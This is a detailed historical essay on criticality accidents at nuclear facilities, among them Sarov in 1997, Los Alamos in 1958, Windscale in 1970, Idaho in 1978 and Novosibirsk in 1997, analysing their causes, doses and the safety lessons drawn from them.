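Three other safeguards were missing that evening. After the daytime run, the specialists had switched off the instrument that would have warned them of rising multiplication, and they had not switched it back on. The control room was empty, although the rules required a third specialist there. Nobody had told the health physicist about the evening's work. All three safeguards depended on somebody remembering or choosing to use them, so one decision to finish quickly disabled them all. The investigators blamed overconfidence and haste (both men had theatre tickets for that night), as well as insufficient control by managers.

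Similar misjudgements led to two accidents at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow three years later. In February 1971 a supervisor knew that replacing an iron reflector with a beryllium one had added only 0.8 per cent of reactivity to one arrangement of fuel. He assumed the same for a new arrangement and skipped the calculation, but the true difference was about 10 per cent. He began flooding the core before the rest of the crew had arrived, without a neutron source and without inserting the safety rods. The core went critical about 50 times. Each burst threw out water, and the pump then refilled the tank. The bursts stopped after five to seven minutes, when the power was cut at the substation. The supervisor and a visiting scientist each received about 1,500 rem (15 sievert) to the feet, and both survived.

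In May the same institute was measuring how many highly enriched fuel rods it took to reach criticality under water at different spacings. The tightest spacing took 1,790 rods, so the tank held nearly seven times as many as were needed at the most reactive spacing. After the experiment, with the safety rods in, four people walked in to look. The supervisor ordered the water drained through the fast valve, though earlier experiments had used the slow one. The rush of water made the plastic base plate sag, and the rods slipped from their upper grid and fanned out to nearly the most reactive spacing. The fuel went critical, and two people died. Nobody had calculated whether the structure would hold. Opening the fast valve was an ordinary way to empty the tank, and the team had no reason to think it would change the spacing of the fuel.

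Western specialists could not learn from most of these deaths at the time. The 1989 edition of the review that McLaughlin and colleagues later expanded covers 41 accidents, including the one at Vinča but none of those at Mayak, Chelyabinsk-70 or the Kurchatov Institute.

### Buenos Aires, September 1983

RA-2 was a very low-power experimental reactor in Buenos Aires that ran with its fuel under water. On 23 September 1983, a qualified operator with 14 years' experience was alone in the reactor room, rearranging the fuel. The procedures required him to drain the tank first, because the fuel would be much further from critical without water, but he left the water in. He had also set two fuel elements just outside the graphite reflector instead of taking them out of the tank, and he was installing two control elements without their neutron-absorbing cadmium plates. The reactor apparently went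 critical as he lowered the second of these into place. He received about 2,000 rad of gamma rays and 1,700 rad of neutrons (37 gray together) and died two days later. Two people in the control room received about 35 rad (0.35 gray) each. Draining the tank was the safeguard most likely to make up for his mistakes with the fuel.

### Sarov, June 1997

By 1997 the weapons laboratory at Sarov, once known as Arzamas-16, had a much better machine than the one at Chelyabinsk-70. On the FKBN-2M, an experimenter built the lower part of an assembly on a table and the upper part on a separate carriage. He then left, and operators closed the two parts from a control room behind about three metres of concrete. If the neutron count rose too high, the table dropped. But experimenters still stacked the parts by hand from nested half-shells of uranium, copper and other materials.

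On the morning of 17 June, A. N. Zakharov, an experimenter with about 20 years' experience, was rebuilding an assembly from 1972, with a ball of enriched uranium 167 mm across inside a copper reflector. The logbook gave the outer diameter of the copper as 205 mm, but he wrote down 265. *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (Klein 1998), a Los Alamos analysis, concludes that he misread a handwritten 0 as a 6. He used the largest copper shells he could find, which measured 258 mm and made the copper 45 mm thick instead of 19.

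He had finished the lower half and was placing the first upper shell, a piece of copper only 8 mm thick, when it slipped from his gloved hand and fell onto the uranium. The assembly went about 6.5 cents past prompt critical. The safety system dropped the table, which was meant to separate two halves that had come too close together. But the whole supercritical assembly was already on the table and went down with it.

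Zakharov's slip resembles Daghlian's, except that Daghlian knew his last brick was too much, while Zakharov thought his assembly was safe. Even if Zakharov had lowered the shell gently, the assembly would have ended up in much the same supercritical state, unless he had noticed the rising count and stopped.

After the first burst, heat expanded the metal and lowered k until the reaction just sustained itself. Whenever the assembly cooled, it shrank, which raised k and the power and warmed it again. The power settled at about 480 watts, and McLaughlin and colleagues put the total at 10¹⁹ fissions, nearly all of them in the days after the burst.

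The Russian authorities gave details to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001) has the fullest account of the doses and the recovery. Its figure for the steady output, 4 to 5 × 10¹³ neutrons per second, is consistent with a power of 480 watts. McLaughlin and colleagues put the first burst at about 4 × 10¹⁵ fissions, but the IAEA puts it at 2 × 10¹⁶. McLaughlin and colleagues also estimate the core's temperature at 865°C, while the IAEA gives 200 to 300°C for the assembly. Klein's estimate of 800 to 1,000°C leaves out heat lost by conduction and is probably too high.

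| Zakharov's dose, from the IAEA | Neutrons | Gamma rays |
|---|---|---|
| Dosimeter on his chest | 45 gray | 3.5 gray |
| Average over the body | about 14 gray | 3.5 gray |
| Hands (calculated) | about 1,700 gray | about 120 gray |

Zakharov left the hall, shut the doors behind him and told his colleagues that the dose would probably kill him. He was in the site's clinic within an hour, and that evening a plane took him to a specialist hospital in Moscow. Surgeons amputated both arms on 19 June because the dying tissue was threatening his life, but he died early the next morning, 66 and a half hours after the accident. The main cause was damage to his blood vessels, which leaked fluid into his lungs and other organs until his heart failed.

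The reaction continued for six and a half days. Nobody could enter the hall, and anything that came near the assembly would reflect neutrons and raise its power. The staff photographed it through a periscope, calculated the effect of each possible move, and tested ideas on models at a nearby facility. They considered cutting the assembly apart with gas or plasma, or using a controlled explosion. Instead, they sent in a robot, which cleared away the other nuclear material and hung a cone-shaped suction cup from the hook of the hall's overhead crane. The crane lowered the cup over the top of the assembly, and the neutron output rose fourfold as it came down. The suction cup then lifted the upper part away, and the reaction stopped in the early hours of 24 June.

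The first public explanation, that equipment had malfunctioned, was wrong. Kudrik (1997) repeated it from a news agency in *Severe accident at nuclear laboratory*, two days after the accident. Klein, writing before the official findings were released, blamed the incorrect dimension, the lack of independent review, and haste. The technical part of Klein's account holds up well. By Klein's calculation, the assembly as Zakharov had written it down would have had a k of about 1.1 when closed, more than ten dollars above critical, and 1.08 even with a 1 cm gap. Anyone who ran that calculation beforehand would have stopped the experiment.

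Other parts of Klein's account are weaker. He says Zakharov left out the neutron source, but the IAEA and McLaughlin and colleagues both describe one at the centre. His picture of a headstrong man hurrying to earn extra money relies on press reports and hearsay. He had better information about why anyone was repeating a 25-year-old experiment, because his laboratory had a contract with Sarov to document old experiments for an international database. Klein believes the managers, stung by criticism of other Russian data, had asked Zakharov to redo some of the old experiments.

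He also mentions that on 11 June Los Alamos had sent Sarov its choice of seven experiments from a list drawn up at Sarov. One was this assembly, with the copper given as 265 mm. If so, the wrong number had already passed through two laboratories with criticality specialists six days before the accident. Los Alamos was choosing entries for a handbook, not approving an experiment, so it had little reason to check the number. But it means that involving more experts would not have helped unless one of them had the job of calculating k.

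Zakharov also broke the rules by not completing the paperwork and by working alone, although the procedures required a supervisor in the hall. The IAEA found that the site's rules and engineering controls had reportedly seemed adequate. It concluded that no organisation can be certain people will follow procedures, so the equipment itself has to provide protection, and it recommended automating such work where feasible.

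### Godiva and the quarter-mile

Los Alamos had largely solved this problem by moving people away from the assemblies. Its best-known assembly of the 1950s was Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of about 54 kg of highly enriched uranium in three sections. Operators used it to produce intense bursts of neutrons, controlling it from a quarter of a mile away. For each burst, they found the settings for delayed critical, raised the top section to let the neutrons die down, lowered it again and shot in a rod worth slightly more than a dollar of reactivity. A normal burst produced about 10¹⁶ fissions in a ten-thousandth of a second, and the sections separated automatically 40 milliseconds later. Godiva safely produced more than a thousand bursts.

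On 3 February 1954 an operator apparently added reactivity by mistake before a neutron had started the chain reaction in the sphere. The burst was nearly six times the normal size. It warped one piece of uranium and bent or broke several steel supports.

The accident of 12 February 1957 was worse. The team had just moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to the sphere for irradiation. Either they underestimated how many neutrons the material would reflect, or it slumped closer. The assembly went 21 cents past prompt critical and produced 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions. The middle of the sphere nearly melted, and the damage was beyond practical repair, so Los Alamos had to speed up work on a replacement. The accident released as much energy as about 0.8 kg of high explosive, but only 1.4 per cent of it became kinetic energy, which is why the building was damaged so little.

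Nobody in the control room received a significant dose in either Godiva accident. Yet the 1957 mistake, if it was one, was similar to the mistake at Chelyabinsk-70, where an expert also misjudged the effect of added polyethylene. The 1957 burst was about twice as large as the one at Chelyabinsk-70, but Godiva's operators were about 400 metres away, while the people at Chelyabinsk-70 stood 0.5 and 1.7 metres from the metal. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so a burst is some 640,000 times weaker at 400 metres than at half a metre, even without counting absorption by the air.

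The Los Alamos experimenters were still making mistakes. Between 1951 and 1962 their remotely operated assemblies had at least seven unintended runaway chain reactions. In April 1952 two people independently made the same arithmetical error about how many uranium plates they could safely stack. The rules required a graph of the neutron counts, which would have exposed the error, but nobody had drawn one. The resulting burst of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions injured no one and damaged no equipment. At Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, an assembly in a shielded vault melted and burned in 1963 after 3.76 × 10¹⁷ fissions, and the highest dose to anyone was 0.12 rem (1.2 millisievert).

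In April 1953 an operator at Sarov, working alone against the rules while most of the team was at lunch, fitted steel stops 5 mm thick instead of 10, and a plutonium assembly closed too far. The burst of about 10¹⁶ fissions melted some of the plutonium. He was at the controls in the next room, and his only recorded dose was 1 rad (0.01 gray), from inspecting the damage two hours later. In March 1963 two people at the same site were adjusting the lift of another machine by hand, with a plutonium assembly still in place, when the assembly closed. That burst was about half the size, but they received roughly 370 and 550 rem (3.7 and 5.5 sievert). Both became seriously ill but lived for decades.

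Distance doesn't protect the person who puts the assembly together. The safest designs therefore limit what a person can build by hand, so that the two parts stay subcritical until the machine closes them. Sarov's procedures required this in 1997, but the limit relied on calculation and earlier experience, and Zakharov had based his limit on the wrong number.

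## Los Alamos in 1958 and Windscale in 1970: plutonium gathered in an unseen layer of solvent

An experimenter like Zakharov knows that the metal in front of him is close to critical. Operators who recover plutonium from waste intend to stay far from criticality, and much of the liquid they handle is too dilute to sustain a chain reaction in any amount. Accidents still happened at Los Alamos in 1958 and at Windscale, a plutonium works in north-west England, in 1970, because plutonium had moved from such liquid into a layer of solvent floating on top.

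### How a solvent collects plutonium

Recovery plants dissolve scrap in nitric acid, which leaves the plutonium in a watery solution along with many impurities. They then mix this solution with an organic solvent, tributyl phosphate thinned with kerosene, which binds the plutonium and leaves most of the impurities behind. The two liquids don't dissolve in each other, so the lighter solvent rises to the top once the mixing stops. The operators draw it off and wash the plutonium out with a fresh watery solution.

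This is safe in columns of favourable geometry, but solvent can also get into wide tanks. The tank in the Los Alamos accident held about 490 litres of liquid and 3.4 kg of plutonium, an average of 6.8 grams per litre. That is just under the limit of about 7 grams per litre, below which no volume can go critical. But the solvent made up only a third of the liquid and held 97 per cent of the plutonium, so its concentration was 20 grams per litre.

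At that concentration the solvent could go critical, and only the flatness of the layer prevented it. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that 0.84 kg of plutonium would have been enough for criticality if the same solvent had formed a sphere. The water underneath contained only about 0.1 gram of plutonium per litre, so sampling it would not have revealed the danger.

### Los Alamos, 30 December 1958

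The plant at Los Alamos recovered plutonium from slag, crucibles and other leftovers, and its solutions normally contained less than 0.1 gram per litre. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1959), in a report that Paxton and Reider helped to write, traced how more than 3 kg of plutonium got into one tank. Heat, acid and the plutonium's own radiation slowly break down tributyl phosphate, and the products combine with plutonium to form solids. These solids had collected in the plant's vessels.

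At the end of 1958 the plant interrupted normal work to take stock of its plutonium, which meant emptying and cleaning the vessels. One tank had an estimated 9 kg of solids at the bottom. The operators stirred the solids up with water and flushed them into a second tank, along with some slurry from an evaporator. Based on past experience, the liquids in the second tank should have contained 97 grams of plutonium. The solids added about 3.4 kg of plutonium.

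The second tank also contained some solvent. After each transfer, the operators blew air through the tank to mix it, bringing the solvent into contact with the solids. They then drew off most of the water and sent the rest to a steel tank about a metre wide, along with the acid they had used to rinse out the last solids. This third tank already held 300 litres of an emulsion, a fine mixture of solvent and alkaline solution. The acid broke the emulsion and freed more solvent, and air bubbles again mixed the contents. When the air stopped, the solvent settled within two and a half minutes into a layer 203 mm thick.

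The plant's procedures required operators to send the slurry from each tank to be filtered separately, so that staff could sample the solids and process them in vessels of favourable geometry. Operators were also meant to keep slurry away from solvent, partly to prevent criticality and partly because the two form an emulsion that is hard to separate. Either precaution would have kept the plutonium out of the solvent layer, and the sampling would have shown how much there was.

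A layer of that concentration in that tank needed to be about 210 mm thick to go critical. The actual layer was 7 mm too thin, which left it about 5 dollars of reactivity below critical, or roughly 70 cents per millimetre. At 4:35 in the afternoon Cecil Kelley, an experienced operator, climbed a two-step ladder, looked in through a sight glass at the top and switched on the stirrer. The blades pushed the water outwards and up the wall, where it displaced the edge of the solvent and thickened the middle, and the tank went prompt critical in about a second. The laboratory estimated that an average thickening of 10 mm would account for the accident.

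McLaughlin and colleagues reconstruct the burst from tests in a similar tank, in which the surface began to move after one second and the liquid was violently agitated after two or three. This implies that the stirrer added about 5 dollars of reactivity per second, which they calculate would produce 2.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions. Chemists estimated the actual number at 1.5 × 10¹⁷ from the fission products in the tank. A rate of 2 dollars per second would match that figure, but the tank would then have taken three seconds to reach prompt critical, and the stirrer would have mixed the layers by then. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the rate was slightly below 5 dollars per second and that the stirring itself helped to end the reaction.

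Gas bubbles probably stopped the first spike, and the stirrer then spread the plutonium through the whole tank, where it was too dilute to go critical again. McLaughlin and colleagues call this shutdown permanent, but it could last only while the liquids stayed mixed. Another worker switched off the stirrer a little later, and the solvent would have separated again within minutes. When staff emptied the tank on 1 January, they did not yet know where in it the plutonium was, so they opened the valve with a three-metre handle from behind a shield and drew the liquid into ten narrow cylinders about 30 metres away. Nearly all the plutonium was in the solvent. The radioactivity of a steel baffle from inside the tank peaked close to the middle of the solvent layer, which was further evidence that the reaction had happened there.

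The burst knocked Kelley off the ladder. He apparently switched the stirrer off and on again, then ran outside and called out that he was "burning up". Two colleagues suspected an acid burn and took him to a shower. His upper body had received about 12,000 rem (120 sievert), plus or minus 50%, and he died less than 35 hours after the accident. His colleagues received 134 and 53 rem (1.3 and 0.5 sievert), mostly from gamma rays after the burst, and suffered no apparent ill effects.

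The laboratory's criticality committee had reviewed the whole plutonium area about a month before the accident. It planned to replace the large tanks with pipes six inches (15 cm) across. It accepted administrative controls for the six to eight months this would take, because they had worked for more than seven years. The laboratory also thought this process relatively safe because so little plutonium went through it. But an accounting rule required some plutonium accounts to balance before operators could process material from others, so plutonium stayed in the plant for long periods and built up. After Kelley's death, the laboratory installed the narrow pipes during the six weeks the plant was shut.

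The nuclear physics needed to predict this accident was already known. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory estimated the critical thickness from measurements that Hanford had made by 1952. The new measurements it planned after the accident were for much drier mixtures, with about ten hydrogen atoms for each plutonium atom, whereas the solvent had over a thousand. The missing information was the amount of plutonium in the solids, which no calculation could have supplied. To predict the accident, someone who knew that amount would still have had to consider what a stirrer does to a floating layer, but few people who knew it would have switched the stirrer on. Paxton wrote in 1999 that publishing the accident had "brought out obscure causes". The stirrer's effect was obscure, but the plant already had a rule against mixing the solids with solvent.

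### Seversk, 2 December 1963

At the Siberian Chemical Combine in Seversk, a Soviet plant that processed highly enriched uranium, solvent collected because the gauges could not detect it. The plant moved liquids by vacuum, and small amounts were always getting into the vacuum lines. Two traps and a holding vessel, each half a metre wide with a rounded bottom, caught this liquid. Each had a gauge that triggered a drain when a conductive liquid reached a set height. The vacuum system also moved tributyl phosphate, a solvent that hardly conducts electricity, but the designers believed that only water-based solutions, which conduct well, would get into the vessels.

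The gauges in the traps worked only when the watery layer beneath the solvent rose high enough to touch them, and the drains then removed one or two litres at a time. The gauge in the holding vessel was twice as high, so more solvent could build up below it. Whenever watery solution came in, it mixed briefly with the solvent, which took up some of its uranium. By 2 December the holding vessel had not been emptied for eight days, and it held about 65 litres of solvent containing 2.14 kg of uranium.

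The criticality alarm sounded at 11:45 that night. Nobody was near the vessel, and the reaction came in weak bursts about 20 minutes apart. The first 11 bursts were spread over more than three hours. Then the staff switched off the vacuum, and solvent that the bursts had thrown into the pipes ran back into the vessel and caused four more bursts.

The next afternoon they poured in 30 litres of cadmium nitrate solution, expecting it to mix with a watery liquid and absorb neutrons. But the solution sank beneath the solvent and lifted the solvent out of the rounded bottom. The solvent's new shape let more neutrons escape, so the vessel became slightly subcritical. They then began siphoning from the bottom, which removed the cadmium solution first. The solvent sank back into the rounded bottom and went critical for the sixteenth time. They kept siphoning until the vessel was empty. The whole accident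 produced about 6 × 10¹⁶ fissions, and nobody received as much as 5 rem (0.05 sievert).

The Los Alamos report on the Kelley accident had warned almost five years earlier that a dissolved absorber such as cadmium may spread unequally between solvent and water. The staff at Seversk might not have seen the report, and they didn't know that the vessel contained solvent. They cleaned these vessels with steam every month, and could have discovered the solvent by sampling the contents or by listing every liquid that the vacuum system moved. By September 1964 the plant had replaced nearly all its vessels with ones of favourable geometry.

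### Windscale, 24 August 1970

Windscale had its accident within two years of the 1968 accident at Mayak, where a solvent layer led to a death. Windscale's recovery plant dissolved about 300 grams of plutonium at a time, roughly half the minimum critical mass, and diluted it to 6 or 7 grams per litre, which was below the minimum critical concentration. A vacuum lifted each 50-litre batch into a transfer vessel about 60 cm across. The batch then drained through a deep U-shaped pipe, or trap, into a feeder that supplied the extraction columns.

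The trap was 7.6 metres deep. The liquid in it sealed the vessel while the vacuum was on and stopped solution from flowing back and spreading contamination. It had to be that deep to withstand the vacuum, because 7.6 metres of a solution 1.3 times as dense as water exerts about the same pressure as ten metres of water, which is nearly one atmosphere.

The trap also kept solvent from draining. Liquid in a U-shaped pipe comes to rest when the columns in the two arms press equally hard at the bottom. Pressure depends on density multiplied by height, and the solvent's density was only 0.96, so a column of solvent of height h balances the watery solution in the other arm when

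0.96 × h = 1.3 × 7.6 metres

This gives a height of 10.3 metres, so solvent on the vessel's side would have to stand 2.7 metres higher than the solution on the other side before it could flow out. Each new batch of solution, being heavier, sank through the solvent and drained from underneath it.

About 40 litres of solvent had collected in this way. It took up plutonium from each batch until it held 2.15 kg, at 55 grams per litre. Evans (1984), in *A Review of Criticality Incidents Within the European Community*, reports a calculation that as few as 18 batches could have been enough, an average of about 120 grams each. The last batch probably added only about 30 grams. Periodic acid rinses removed some plutonium but left the solvent behind, so the concentration may have risen and fallen several times. The solvent's chemical decay showed it had been there for at least several months. McLaughlin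 and colleagues put the upper limit at about two years, while Evans thinks several years more likely.

The alarm sounded at 6:15 p.m., as a batch was finishing its transfer. The two men in the plant left at once and received no more than 2 rad (0.02 gray) each. The reaction lasted less than ten seconds and produced only about 10¹⁵ fissions, which released too little energy to warm 40 litres of solvent by even one degree. Heat and bubbles, which stop most solution accidents, therefore could not have stopped this one.

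This worried the investigators, who thought the vessel might contain tens of kilograms of solid plutonium that any disturbance could set off again. They cut a hole in the concrete roof and lowered an optical probe through the vacuum pipe. The vessel should have been empty, but it contained about 22 cm of liquid. A probe that measured electrical conductivity gave a weak reading, the first sign that the liquid was not watery. They removed the liquid a couple of litres at a time.

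To find out how the reaction had started and stopped, investigators built a transparent copy of the vessel and filled it with harmless liquids. Filling took about four minutes. The incoming solution fell in a smooth jet through the solvent and churned up a band of emulsion about 5 cm thick where the two liquids met. After a final rush lasting about two seconds, the jet stopped, and the emulsion separated over the next 5 to 10 seconds.

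They then calculated k for each stage with a Monte Carlo program, which follows simulated neutrons one by one. While the jet was running, it kept the vessel subcritical by making a hole of weak solution through the middle of the solvent. When the jet stopped, the hole closed while the emulsion remained, and k peaked at about 5 dollars above its value during filling and 10 to 15 dollars above its value after the emulsion had separated. The chain reaction could therefore run only in the few seconds between the end of the jet and the collapse of the emulsion. In their short account *Criticality Incident*, Daniels, Howells and Hughes, who worked for the plant's operator, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, say they think the vessel probably went prompt critical.

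### What calculation could have shown

The investigation at Windscale found that nobody had broken the criticality rules. Every batch had met the limits on mass and concentration, which looked like two separate protections. The limits were not independent in the sense that double contingency requires, because the trapped solvent defeated both by carrying plutonium over from one batch to the next and concentrating it.

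The science of 1970 could explain this whole mechanism. The balance in the trap is elementary physics, the plant's own process was solvent extraction, and the computer program could calculate k for any arrangement of the liquids. An engineer who had asked what 40 litres of solvent would do in the transfer vessel could have worked out that it would stay there and collect plutonium. The brief dangerous state after the jet stopped would have been much harder to find without the transparent model, but engineers didn't need to find it to decide that solvent must not collect in the vessel.

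Calculation could not show whether solvent would get into the vessel, or how much. The investigators never established where it came from, though the official inquiry thought the source was probably liquids recycled in the plant. McLaughlin and colleagues cite the accident as an example of how impractical it is to calculate the probability of a criticality accident in a particular process. Their example is fair, since even people who knew which vessel had gone critical struggled to explain the accident.

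In *Transient analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident* (2024), Daniels, Williams and Eaton modelled the burst with equations for neutrons, heat and bubbles. With 39.75 litres of solvent and an emulsion band up to 5.4 cm thick, the model gave 9 × 10¹⁴ fissions, very close to the estimate. Several other arrangements could have produced a similar burst, so the match doesn't establish exactly what was in the vessel.

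Evans writes that nobody anticipated the build-up and that 15 years of operation had given no sign of it. This excuse is weaker than it sounds, because the plant had recovered plutonium from residues for only six of those years, since a conversion in 1964. After the accident, the investigators also found 7 litres of solvent with 45 grams of plutonium per litre in a neighbouring transfer vessel, and 12 litres of much weaker solvent in a trap on the other production line. These were signs of a build-up, but nobody had looked inside the vessels. The Los Alamos report on the Kelley accident had also been on public sale since 1959, for 50 cents.

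After the accident, Windscale fitted drains to the traps and installed neutron monitors on every vessel whose shape did not by itself prevent criticality. Plutonium gives off neutrons whether it is in water, solvent or solids, so a monitor can reveal a build-up by a route that nobody predicted. Los Alamos was testing neutron detectors for the same purpose in 1959.

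## Idaho in 1978 and Novosibirsk in 1997: slow changes that nobody measured

At Windscale nobody had foreseen that solvent would collect in the transfer vessel. Analysts at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant had foreseen the hazard that led to the accident of 17 October 1978 and had specified safeguards against it. Designers at a fuel factory in Novosibirsk, in Siberia, had calculated that two thin tanks were safe, yet a chain reaction started in them on 15 May 1997. In each plant, some conditions that the analysis relied on had changed without anyone measuring the change, over a month in Idaho and over more than a decade in Novosibirsk.

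### How a washing column came to trap uranium

The Idaho plant recovered highly enriched uranium from spent reactor fuel by solvent extraction, as Windscale did with plutonium. In the first column, uranium passed from a watery solution into solvent. The solvent then rose through a second column, the scrub column, where a clean watery stream flowed down and washed out the remaining fission products. The plant dissolved aluminium nitrate in this stream, at 0.75 molar (about 160 grams per litre), to stop it from washing out the uranium too.

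Small changes in the concentration of aluminium nitrate greatly change how uranium divides between the solvent and the water. *ICPP Criticality Event of October 17, 1978* (1980), a summary of the official investigation in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, gives measurements. At 1 molar and with no acid present, a litre of solvent holds 13 times as much uranium as a litre of water. At 0.5 molar it holds 1.2 times as much, and with no aluminium nitrate only 0.003 times as much. The plant used this effect in its third column, where weak acid without the salt washed the uranium out of the solvent.

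A water valve had been leaking for about a month into the 13,400-litre tank where staff made up the aluminium nitrate solution. The leak added less than a tenth of a litre a minute, which raised the level by about 1 per cent a day. As the plant used up the solution, the leak diluted a smaller and smaller amount. The investigators calculated a concentration of 0.7 molar in mid-September, 0.5 on 26 September and 0.31 on 1 October. An evaporator fault then kept the process idle until 13 October, but the valve went on leaking, and by 17 October the concentration was 0.08 molar.

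The scrub column was now stripping uranium out of the solvent, as the third column was meant to do. Its watery stream carried that uranium back into the first column's feed, and the solvent picked it up again and returned it to the scrub column. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the scrub column held about 10 kg of uranium, compared with slightly less than 1 kg in normal operation.

The column was 20 cm across, but the section at its foot, where the liquids separated, was 61 cm across and was safe only while the uranium concentration stayed low. After an accident in 1961, the same plant had put a grid of neutron-absorbing borated steel in another such section, according to a history by Idaho National Laboratory. The water-based liquid in the scrub column normally held a few tenths of a gram of uranium per litre, far below the 11 grams at which a large enough volume can go critical.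 On 17 October it held about 22 grams per litre, of which 18 were uranium-235.

The investigators inferred from two air monitors that the reaction's power was at first doubling about every 25 minutes, which corresponds to a k of 1.00004, or 0.6 cents above delayed critical. Each degree of warming lowered k by about 0.0001, and an extra 0.006 grams of uranium per litre raised it by the same amount. The two effects stayed roughly in balance for about 25 minutes.

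The operator had been having trouble with the column since about eight o'clock. When he noticed its pressure building up, he lowered the pressure at the outlet. This was a reasonable response, but it let 10 to 20 litres run out of the wide section, and richer solution dropped in from the narrow part above. In *Reflections on the 1978 ICPP Criticality Accident*, Jensen and Robert Wilson, who was the plant's criticality safety manager at the time, say they think this raised the concentration by one or two grams per litre almost at once. They call their numbers conjecture, but detectors on the exhaust gas recorded a sharp spike, and McLaughlin and colleagues think the column came close to prompt critical.

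Alarms went off at 8:40 p.m., and the staff had left the building by 9:06. The operator had shut off the feeds but left the column's mixing plates moving. Their mixing probably ended the reaction by diluting the solution at the bottom. The accident produced about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ fissions, about 18 times as many as the burst that killed Cecil Kelley at Los Alamos. Heavy shielding surrounded the column, so nobody received a significant dose.

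### The missing signals

The plant had several ways of discovering the dilution, and all of them failed.

| Signal | What it would have revealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Density alarm on the tank where staff made up the solution | Falling concentration | The alarm was out of order |
| Density recorder and alarm on the smaller tank that fed the column | Diluted solution on its way to the column | Managers approved it in September 1976, but nobody had installed it |
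| Chart recorder for the level in the make-up tank | A rise of 1 per cent a day | It ran out of paper in September, and nobody replaced the roll until after the accident |
| Sample to check the solution before it went to the column | The concentration itself | Staff did not take it, and the instructions on the plant floor were an old version without this step |
| Volume moved to the feed tank | More solution leaving the make-up tank than anyone had prepared | Nobody noticed |

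Staff took a sample on 27 September to test for impurities. It contained 0.47 molar aluminium nitrate, but the result was not available until after the accident.

The analysts also believed that the alarm had been installed. Its approval had started a change to the plant's drawings, but two years later the installation had still not been done. Because the process was highly radioactive, the analysts worked from the drawings, which showed the alarm. On paper, two instruments and two rules protected the column. When Wilson reviewed the analysis on the night of the accident, looking for clues, these controls still "appeared robust".

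Double contingency relies on two failures rarely overlapping. The chance of overlap depends on how long each failure lasts as well as how often it occurs, so a safeguard that fails unnoticed can be far weaker than its failure rate suggests. Suppose two independent alarms each work for ten years on average before failing. If each failure is repaired within a day, each alarm is out of action for about one day in 3,650, and both are out for about one day in 13 million. If each failure goes unnoticed for two years, each alarm is out of action for a sixth of the time, and both are out for one day in 36.

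The failures in Idaho were not independent either. Almost all the supervisors and managers the investigators interviewed knew that staff did not generally follow the procedures. People without the required certification were doing operating tasks, and the operators' experience had fallen sharply in the previous two years. Such lax practice could disable all the plant's rule-based safeguards at once.

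### What the 1974 analysis missed

The plant's 1974 safety review identified dilute aluminium nitrate as a criticality risk, but its analysts wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the solution to stop flowing. The solution was flowing the whole time, and dilution alone was enough to cause the accident. The review also lacked proper limits to keep diluted solution out of the column and did not define what operators should do if the column's alarms sounded.

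Wilson and Jensen write that criticality evaluation at the plant had been "excessively focused on the physics of subcriticality and not on risk assessment", and McLaughlin and colleagues repeat the judgement almost word for word. The analysts had concentrated on the quantities that keep a column subcritical and thought too little about the sequences of events that could change those quantities. Wilson had been responsible for criticality safety at the plant, which gives the criticism more weight.

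The analysts' mistake doesn't fully explain the accident. They had called for the right safeguards, and the investigators found that following the sampling rule alone would have prevented the accident. The investigators identified the probable cause as a failure of management and review to maintain controls that the plant already knew it needed. The wrong assumption may have made the missing controls seem less urgent, since dilution alone looked harmless, but there is no direct evidence of this.

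The plant stayed shut for two years. Before it restarted, engineers added a system that responded automatically to readings of acidity, conductivity, flow and density, and working out accident scenarios became a regular part of criticality safety.

### Novosibirsk: crust in a safe-looking tank

The Soviet Union set up the Novosibirsk plant in 1949 to make fuel for its plutonium-producing reactors, according to a report by Kudrik (1997) six days after the accident. In Building 17, the plant made fuel rods from uranium oxide and aluminium. Workers finished the rods by dipping each batch in lye, water and nitric acid to remove surface defects. The dipping also took off a little uranium oxide. Workers then drained the used liquids into a narrow vessel and pumped them through about 100 metres of pipe into two receiver tanks.

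Each tank was an upright slab 3.5 metres high, 2 metres long and 100 mm thick, and held about 650 litres. A bare slab of highly enriched uranium solution has to be at least 125 mm thick to go critical. Steel sheets stood 140 mm from the tank walls to keep other objects from getting close enough to reflect many neutrons back in.

The plant controlled the number of rods in a batch, the temperature, the chemicals and the dipping times. It didn't measure the uranium in the used liquids, and had no equipment in the building to do so, because every vessel except the dipping baths had a favourable geometry on paper. For the annual stocktaking, staff treated the whole building as a single unit, so a small loss from each batch went unnoticed in the total. The tanks received up to 300 transfers a year. If the uranium later found in them had built up evenly over the 13 years since the process was standardised,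 each transfer would have added only about 6 grams.

The regulator had approved the tanks for uranium enriched to no more than 36 per cent. In the mid-1980s the plant switched to 90 per cent without consulting the regulator, so each gram of uranium contained two and a half times as much uranium-235.

In 1996 staff opened the narrow collection vessel and found 5.5 kg of solid deposit, about 69 per cent of it uranium. Some of the uranium was only 36 per cent enriched, so the deposit had been growing for more than ten years. Staff dissolved the deposit with nitric acid but did not check the pipes or the two tanks further down the line, which had received the same liquids. The safety limits for that equipment did not require checks for uranium build-up.

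### Six excursions and a failed dose of boron

At 10:00 on 15 May 1997 an operator drained the used liquids from another batch and then pumped them to the tanks for about 15 minutes. The criticality alarm sounded at 10:55, and everyone left the building. Five more excursions followed over the next 26 hours.

| Start | Fissions | Time for power to double | Excess reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May, 10:55 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 seconds | 67 cents |
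| 15 May, 18:50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 77 seconds | 9 cents |
| 15 May, 22:05 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 147 seconds | 5 cents |
| 16 May, 02:27 | about 10¹⁴ | not estimated | not estimated |
| 16 May, 07:10 | about 10¹⁴ | not estimated | not estimated |
| 16 May, 13:00 | about 10¹⁴ | not estimated | not estimated |

The tanks contained a hard crust, a slurry of oxide particles and a weak solution. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that the particles sank and packed together, which raised k until the reaction started. Gas bubbles then stopped it. The bursts grew weaker, and after the fifth the tanks were in a nearly steady state that could have lasted indefinitely.

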